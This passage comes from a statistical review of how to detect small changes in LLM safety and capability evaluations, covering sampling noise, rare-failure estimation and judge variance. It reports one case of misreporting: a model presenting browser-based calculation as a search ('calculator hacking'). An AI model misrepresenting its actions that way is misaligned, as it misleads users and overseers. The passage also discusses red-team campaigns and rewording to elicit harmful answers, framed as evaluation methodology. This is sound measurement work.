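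Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation between runs. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold. In one pair of passes, its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or word fragments) and then differed by a few words. One pass then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the pass that searched the directory solved the task.

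The lower temperature also cut the success rate of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Even when the average stays the same, lowering the temperature may only move noise from the outputs to the items. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Setting the temperature to zero turns every probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance across items from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the outputs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the items at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

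The agent results allow a rough estimate of both parts of the variance. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems in the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. The full standard error for one pass over 500 fresh problems would be 2.1 points. The square of 1.5 is about half the square of 2.1, so about half the variance came from differences between repeated passes.

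The paper's recommendation of nine passes per agent to detect a two-point difference accounts only for variation between repeated runs. It leaves out ω², the variance across problems in the true difference between the agents, which more passes cannot reduce. If ω² were 0.02 (an invented value), nine passes over the 500 problems would detect a difference of 2.7 points, and even unlimited passes could not reliably detect one smaller than 1.8.

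Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found similar instability on longer scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, they tested 432 agent configurations five times on each of four tasks, varying the model, time limit, instructions and information given to the agent. Across the three tasks pooled in the analysis, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and about 61% among all completed runs.

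These percentages compare repeats with configurations, not with items, so they don't give a value of σ² for Miller's formula. They also depend on how different the configurations are. Some agents received a full recipe for the task and others received no help, which made a large difference to their scores. Two versions that differ only by a patch would probably have much closer average scores, so repeats would account for a larger share of the variance.

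### Items that are related to each other

The earlier correction for items that share a source, such as a reading passage or an attack template, needs an estimate of their correlation. Miller adapts the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that works directly from the scores:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same source. If items from one source tend to have high or low scores together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel.

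Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to discarding about nine tenths of the items, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error rose by 88% on MGSM, which presents 250 mathematics problems in several languages, but only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

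When comparing two versions, the evaluator applies the same correction to the item-by-item differences. Pairing removes difficulty that the versions share, including the difficulty of a whole passage or template. But a patch that blocks one attack template is likely to block most of its variants too, so the differences may still be clustered. In that case, adding ten variants of a known template is closer to repeating an item ten times than to adding ten new items. Wang's estimates don't include this correction and could overstate the precision of tests with many related items.

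Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of sources, because the central limit theorem applies to the sources rather than the items. The 28 seeds in Goel and Gurevych's privacy test would be a small sample.

### Pooling information with a hierarchical model

An evaluator can build the structure of the data into a statistical model instead of correcting the standard error afterwards. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a method and software for this in *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. They developed the method partly for agent evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results.

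For yes-or-no results, the software models each run as a draw with some probability p. It models the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects, such as those of the model version, task type and item. In a hierarchical version, the effects of related items or categories come from a common distribution, whose spread the software estimates along with the other parameters. The calculation starts from priors and returns a probability distribution for each effect. Because it uses individual results, it can handle categories with different numbers of items or repeats.

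The common distribution leads to partial pooling, in which each category's estimate moves toward the overall average, and moves further when the category has little data. Suppose that a safety test has an average failure rate of 5%, that true rates vary between attack categories with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that one category has 4 failures in 20 runs (all invented figures). A simple version of the calculation, done directly on percentages, gives the category's own data a weight of

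0.04² / (0.04² + 0.05 × 0.95/20) = 0.40.

The estimate is therefore 5% + 0.40 × 15 points, or about 11%, instead of the observed 20%. With 40 failures in 200 runs, the weight would be 0.87 and the estimate about 18%.

Pooling improves the estimates if the categories really are similar, because an extreme result from 20 runs is often partly luck. But if an update has opened a new weakness in just one category, pooling hides some of it. In the example, it would nearly halve the estimated failure rate of the category that most needs attention. An evaluator looking for such a weakness should report the raw count next to the pooled estimate, and then collect more runs in that category.

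The evaluator also has to choose the priors, decide which effects to include and check that the estimation has converged, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable work. They suggest treating two models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap. That rule is too strict for finding small changes because, with equal standard errors and independent estimates, it requires a difference about 40% larger than the usual threshold. Calculating an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

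The evidence for hierarchical models is encouraging but not decisive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. But pooling makes estimates steadier by design, so this stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

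NIST, the US standards institute, compared closely related mixed models with simpler methods on real and simulated benchmarks. When the assumptions fitted the data, both gave similar estimates of accuracy, and the mixed models estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. The mixed models rely on more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them against the data. For one comparison on a large set of shared items, paired differences with clustered standard errors need fewer assumptions and will usually be enough. A hierarchical model is more useful when the same few hundred runs must cover many categories.

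## How can a change in a very rare behaviour be measured?

A model that completes 1,000 runs without failing has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true rate may well be higher. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs with no failures, an evaluator can exclude rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% remains plausible, since a model with that rate would complete 1,000 runs without failing 37% of the time.

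The rule gives an upper limit for one model but doesn't help much in comparing two, because two versions that both complete 1,000 clean runs could have true rates of 0.2% and 0.002%. If only the new version fails, it has to fail at least six times before the difference is significant, the same minimum as in the sign test.

Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 runs per model, according to the two-proportion formula. In that many runs, the two models would fail about 24 and 47 times. Detecting a doubling of any low rate takes nearly the same number of failures, but rarer failures take more runs to collect. Detecting a doubling from one failure in a million takes 23.5 million runs per model.

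### What a clean result is worth

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. For example, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time, so a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. The same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3 if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and hardly shifts them if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

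A single failure can also be weak evidence for the higher of two possible failure rates, or even evidence for the lower one. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 runs shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times.

The number of clean runs needed to shift the odds tenfold is inversely proportional to the failure rate. It is 458 when the higher rate is 1%, about 4,600 at 0.1%, 46,000 at 0.01% and 460,000 at 0.001%. If an evaluator can do at most 100,000 independent runs, a clean result cannot even double the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for such rare behaviours, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

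These figures measure only how strong a clean result would be as evidence, and an evaluator may be unlikely to get one. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has only about a one in ten chance of completing 458 runs without a failure. An evaluator who requires a clean result would therefore reject most models with an acceptable failure rate, and one who allows a few failures needs more runs. Kaur also distinguishes certifying one model from comparing two. A clean result on AdvBench would be strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but the benchmark is far too small to reliably detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% between versions.

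A more discriminating test provides more evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

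A test that finds no failures also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

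### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to close this gap by testing new models on past user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. A judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to made-up facts. Once the new model was in use, the researchers applied the same judge to its real conversations and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

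Most of the rates were between 1 and 400 per 100,000 replies, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier releases contained about 200,000 conversations each, so a failure at that rate would appear about once in each. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

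Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found none. By the rule of three, that would exclude rates above 0.4 per 100,000. They claim to exclude only rates above 2.9 per 100,000, because they allow for up to ten unknown behaviours and assume that their automated audit detects a behaviour only if it occurs at least ten times. They also assume that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs that often. The evidence for this is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit found the one new behaviour that had appeared in an earlier release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

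Deployment simulation can compare two models, since both can reply to the same conversations. Williams and colleagues checked whether it predicted the direction of change in nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that previously caused failures, was right in 7. For smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance, with the simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the existing test in 9.

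Sampling noise alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose each model replies to 200,000 separate conversations. If the true rates are 10 and 15 per 100,000, the measured rates will be in the right order about 92% of the time. If the true rates are 10 and 11, this falls to 62%. Finding a significant difference is much harder than getting the order right, and even in the first case the power to find one is only 29%.

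For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared their forecasts with a guess that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than this guess. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, so an evaluator interested in small changes would have done better to assume no change.

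The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own conversations, so that any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulated and real software environments explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

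If both versions reply in the same simulated environment, errors that affect them equally cancel out. Using the same conversations also keeps changes in what users ask from affecting the comparison. This matters because the typical category varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, although updates during each release may have contributed to the weekly variation.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation was right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

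### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing outputs from a different model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. If P(x) is the probability of output x under the model being tested and Q(x) its probability under the sampling model, the estimate from k outputs is

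failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. An output that the sampling model produces 5,000 times too often counts as one five-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, provided the sampling model can produce every failure that the original model can.

Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt once in 10,000 runs, and the sampling model produces each of those failures 5,000 times as often. Half of the sampling model's outputs are then failures, each with a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. With 100 outputs, the evaluator would see about 50 failures and estimate a rate of 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be a tenth of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to match that.

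The method goes wrong if the sampling model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the original model has two ways of failing, each with probability 0.00005. The sampling model produces the first half the time and the second only once in a million outputs, so the weights are 0.0001 for the first and 50 for the second. In 999 out of 1,000 evaluations with 1,000 outputs each, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining one, a single output with a weight of 50 pushes the estimate to 5%, which is 500 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but evaluators who get the low figure can't tell from their data that it is wrong, because all the weights they see are equal.

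Long outputs make such mismatches hard to avoid. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each of 200 tokens were 5% more likely under the original model, the weight would be about 17,000.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five small open models. They sampled from altered, less safe versions of the models under test, which they kept similar enough to the originals to limit the spread of the weights. For comparison, they also drew 10,000 outputs per request from the unaltered models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.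 With that many attempts, even very rare false alarms by the judge would raise the second figure. The ranking of models also depended on the number of attempts, with Llama looking safer than Qwen 2.5 7B up to about 1,000 attempts per request and less safe beyond that.

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. But 10,000 ordinary outputs contain only one such failure on average, so the ordinary estimate was itself very imprecise. The researchers also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures. A request with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore stay in the comparison only if its 10,000 ordinary outputs included a failure, and its ordinary estimate would then be at least ten times too high.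 The results therefore don't establish how accurate importance sampling is for the rarest failures.

To detect a doubling with 80% power, an evaluator needs a standard error of about 17.5% of each model's rate. For a prompt on which the rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer runs would reduce the 235,000 ordinary runs per model to between 12,000 and 24,000. For both estimates, the sampling model must also produce the different ways of failing often enough. If an update creates a new way of failing that the sampling model rarely produces, the new version will look safer than it is.

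Yang and colleagues tested a related method on much rarer events. Their sampling model is a copy of the original with its parameters adjusted to make the event more common without making the importance weights too uneven. They used two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below one in ten million, even after counting the training of the sampling model.

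With 128 outputs per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is close for so few outputs, but too imprecise for most comparisons. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the rate would have to change by a factor of more than 200 to be detected reliably by comparing two such estimates. A hundred times as many outputs would reduce that factor to about 1.75, provided the errors come from sampling noise rather than poor coverage.

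Both studies estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt, so importance sampling reduces the noise from the model's random outputs but not the noise from the choice of prompts, which can be enormous for rare failures. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective rewording. A precise comparison on a few prompts could therefore miss most of the change that users would experience. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

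### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Another way to estimate a small probability is to write it as a product of larger ones. Suppose one reply in ten exceeds a certain length, one in ten of those exceeds a greater length, and so on for four steps. The probability of the longest replies is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. At each step, the evaluator keeps the prompts that produced the longest replies and generates variations of them. With 1,000 runs per step, the standard error would be at least 19% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need nearly 280,000 runs for the same precision.

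Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to study excessively long and repetitive replies. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed access only to the models' replies. The method requires a graded measure of severity, such as length, because a yes-or-no label doesn't show which prompts came closest to a failure.

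The method suits comparisons because every model can face the same distribution of prompts. But a mathematical procedure builds those prompts by selecting tokens with the help of another language model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. They report that the method can work with as few as 200 runs. If an evaluator split those runs among the four steps above, the standard error would be at least 85% of the estimate, far too large to detect a doubling.

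*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimators on very small models with one, two or four layers. The estimators were used to find the probability that a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely output, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and so estimated the probability as zero. A second method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probability.

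When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of splitting, did better than the second in two of the three models and about as well in the third. If underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that overestimated could do better. Giving underestimates more weight may be right when deciding whether one model is safe enough. When comparing two versions, overestimates are harmless only if they inflate both rates by the same factor, and two estimates of zero provide no information about the change.

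### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a run on that prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Prompts differ in this probability even when no run produces the behaviour, and the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk in a large deployment.

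The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability x to a score, −log(−log x), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

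Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the assumption, it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the highest probability is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders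 of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

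Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates to predict the highest failure probability among new prompts, and report that the predictions were close. However, their 7,725 prompts were rewordings of 309 requests. If the prompts were split at random, versions of the same request would appear in both the set used to make the prediction and the set of new prompts, which would make the prediction easier.

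The extreme-value forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. The test set must also be large enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a deployment with billions of requests would require extrapolating much further.

Jones and colleagues ran one comparative test, which was between two models that write attack prompts rather than two models under attack. They forecast which of the two would find the more effective prompt on a fixed budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. An evaluator could use the same prompts to make forecasts for two versions of a model, which might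 cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. If the errors did not cancel, a tenfold error would hide a doubling of the risk.

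## How much noise does the judge add?

The measured failure rate can change even when the model's outputs stay the same, if the evaluator reruns the judge, rewords its instructions or uses a different judge model. A rerun usually changes few verdicts, and the changes are largely independent from item to item, so they average out over a large test set. New instructions or a new judge can shift many verdicts in the same direction, and adding items does not remove that shift.

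### Running the same judge again

Evaluators often fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, expecting the same verdicts every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four judges. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, making each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most verdicts were the same in all ten runs. Gemini's verdicts varied on 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

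These flips add little noise. If a judge answers yes with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of one verdict is q(1 − q). The variance from rerunning the judge is therefore half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the total variance of a single verdict is 0.25, so the judge's inconsistency accounts for a tenth of it. Over 500 prompts, a perfectly consistent judge would lower the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 percentage points. The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), already includes this noise because it affects each verdict independently.

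Ayyagari's rankings agree with this arithmetic. Gemini, as the judge, could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard, and the number would still have been six with a perfectly consistent judge. Rerunning the judge made more difference when models were nearly tied and the judge was less consistent. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

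At low failure rates, judge inconsistency can account for a larger share of the single-run variance. With a measured failure rate of 2%, a flip rate of 1% would account for about a quarter of it.

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared the noise from rerunning the judges with the noise from rerunning the chatbots. Three chatbots answered 120 questions about office documents three times, and a panel of three judges graded each set of answers three times. A chatbot's score had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 points when the same answers were regraded, and 0.25 to 0.45 points when new answers were collected. The response noise was 1.6 to 3.1 times the judge noise (roughly 2.6 to 9.6 times in variance), so on this benchmark a second set of answers would reduce noise more than a second grading.

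That result doesn't measure how much the choice of judge matters, because the panel stayed the same throughout. Dropping one member of the panel left the verdict unchanged on only 78% to 89% of the graded claims.

Cached responses can hide rerun noise. When Anand (2026) first repeated a set of judge calls in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

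### Rewording the instructions

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* separates the effect of policy wording from the noise of rerunning a judge. Its judges read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then called the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers first ran each judge three times with the same policy. They then reworded the policy and kept only the versions that all three annotators considered equivalent to the original.

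Rerunning the judges with nothing changed flipped 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Beyond those flips, rewording that kept the meaning the same flipped another 3.5% to 7.6% for three of the four smaller judges. Moving exceptions from individual rules to a section at the front flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts. The largest single figure was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after changes to sentence structure.

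Without subtracting rerun noise, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge, because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each rewording. But it changed almost as many on a plain rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier judge, flipped no more often under rewording than on a rerun. The researchers still classify 31% of its flips as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases with equivalent policies, but that figure doesn't subtract rerun noise, which could explain most or all of them.

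The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Of the 516 flips, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The paper concludes that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but in its own data they reacted much more strongly to the meaningful ones.

Flips can also cancel each other out, so a flip rate only shows how far the failure rate could move at most. Zhang measured the movement directly by giving one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve different sets of instructions. Across those sets, the failure rate varied by 24 points for DeepSeek V3, by 17 to 19 points for GLM-5 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was also one of the models tested), and by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1.

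Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where the measured failure rate varied by 39.6 points. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as a failure. In the other six categories, the range was 0 to 5.4 points, similar to the extra flips in the policy study. The range for harassment was zero because the judge found no failures under any wording, so it is weak evidence that harassment verdicts are stable.

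Some of the instructions may have suggested a stricter threshold than others. Zhang wrote them in four groups of three, and the third version in each group nearly always gave the highest failure rate. Differences in phrasing within a group changed one model's rate by up to 20.1 points.

Rewording also changed which model looked safer. Zhang resampled the test requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two wordings ranked a pair of models differently. This happened in 84% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some reversals are almost inevitable with twelve wordings and models whose failure rates are this close. DeepSeek V3, which had by far the highest failure rate, almost never changed places with another model.

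### Using a different judge

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared rerunning a judge with replacing it on the same kinds of output. When one judge graded an output ten times, its scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three judges from different companies, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221.

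Part of the gap arose because some judges scored more strictly overall. GPT-4o Mini gave an average score of 0.82 for faithfulness to a source document, and Mistral Large 3 gave 0.90. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, so adding a constant to one judge's scores would not make them agree. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the connection the answer made, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

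Changing the judge can also change how models rank. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari's Gemini judge put about 8 of 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from Sonnet 4.5, and about 13 in the opposite order from Sonnet 4.6. Some answers had been cut off at a length limit, which may have increased the disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of general prompts, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about the order of only one pair.

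Messing provides a breakdown for a safety test. He took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and collected 141 replies from four models. Three judges graded every reply, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the overall average:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
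| Judges differ in general strictness | 43.8% |
| Replies differ from one another | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to rewording | 12.4% |
| Rewording has the same effect on all judges | under 0.5% |
| Verdicts vary between repeats | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve differences between judges add up to 73%. That total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, although three judges are a small sample of those an evaluator might use.

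Messing's figures for rewording help explain Zhang's results. Rewording shifted different judges' scores in different ways and had little effect on their average. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so the effect of rewording could not average out.

These shares depend on the design. Adding replies would shrink their contribution to the noise, so the judges would account for a larger share. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A rough calculation from his shares suggests that spending the same money on nine times as many replies, still with one judge and one wording, would reduce it by only about a tenth.

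The 43.8% figure does not apply to a comparison between two versions of a model, because most of a judge's general strictness cancels out. Any difference in how the judge treats the two versions remains, and Messing notes that his analysis does not capture it.

### Why more items cannot replace more judges

Anand's model does include that effect. It writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + version + item + judge + (version × item) + (version × judge) + (item × judge) + remainder.

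The terms in brackets are interactions. The version × judge term, for instance, is how far a judge's scores for one version depart from what the version's quality and the judge's general strictness would predict. If both versions face the same items and judges, the item, judge and item × judge terms are the same in both scores and disappear from the difference. The rest gives

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(vi)/n + σ²(vj)/J + σ²(vij)/(nJ) + σ²(e)/(nJR)],

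where n is the number of items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge grades each output. The letters v, i and j stand for version, item and judge, and e is the noise from rerunning a judge. If the model answers each item once, the randomness in its outputs is part of the first term.

The version × judge term has no n in it because a judge's bias for or against a version is the same draw on every item. If a judge is slightly too lenient towards the new version's polite refusals, scoring 10,000 items won't average that leniency out. Each additional judge's bias is a separate draw, so averaging over J judges divides the variance by J.

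Suppose that each judge's failure rate for a version typically differs from the predicted rate by 0.5 percentage points (an invented figure). A comparison of two versions includes two of these errors, so a single judge contributes a standard error of 0.7 points to the difference. Without judge error, 10,000 runs per version would measure a rise from 2% to 3% with a standard error of 0.22 points, and the minimum detectable change would be 0.6 points. Judge error raises these figures to 0.74 and 2.1 points. Using four judges would lower the minimum detectable change to 1.2 points.

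With 500 runs per version, the same judge noise would raise the standard error only from 1.0 to 1.2 points. A single judge is therefore a minor problem in a small evaluation but can be the main problem in a large one.

Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments by nine judges of general chat answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). With one judge and 30 of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a difference had to reach 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5 to be significant. Using all 80 questions lowered this threshold only to 0.54. Like Wang's figures, these are significance thresholds, and 80% power would require a true difference about 43% larger. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than 0.54 points.

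How much noise a judge adds depends on the judge and the task. Anand calculated the highest reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited items, where reliability is the share of variance in the systems' scores that reflects real differences. On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 for all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current judges.

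In a matched comparison, using MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers also cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, almost eliminating it. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage varied from system to system. Evaluators who use such comparisons should present every pair in both orders. These comparisons also show only which version's replies are worse and don't measure either version's failure rate.

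Anand's systems ranged from 2023 models to current frontier models. Judges probably treat two versions of one model more alike than they treat such different systems, which would make the version × judge term smaller. But a patch that changes the style of refusals could make the term larger, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologetic phrasing influences judges.

### What cancels when one judge grades both versions

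The table summarises what happens to each judge effect when the same judge, with the same instructions, grades both versions on the same items.

| Judge effect | Does it cancel? | What reduces the remainder? |
|---|---|---|
| General strictness | Mostly | More judges or wordings |
| Strictness on certain prompts | Mostly | More items |
| Odd verdicts on particular replies | Only if the replies are similar | More items |
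| Different treatment of the two versions | No | More judges |
| Random changes between reruns | No | More items or regrading |

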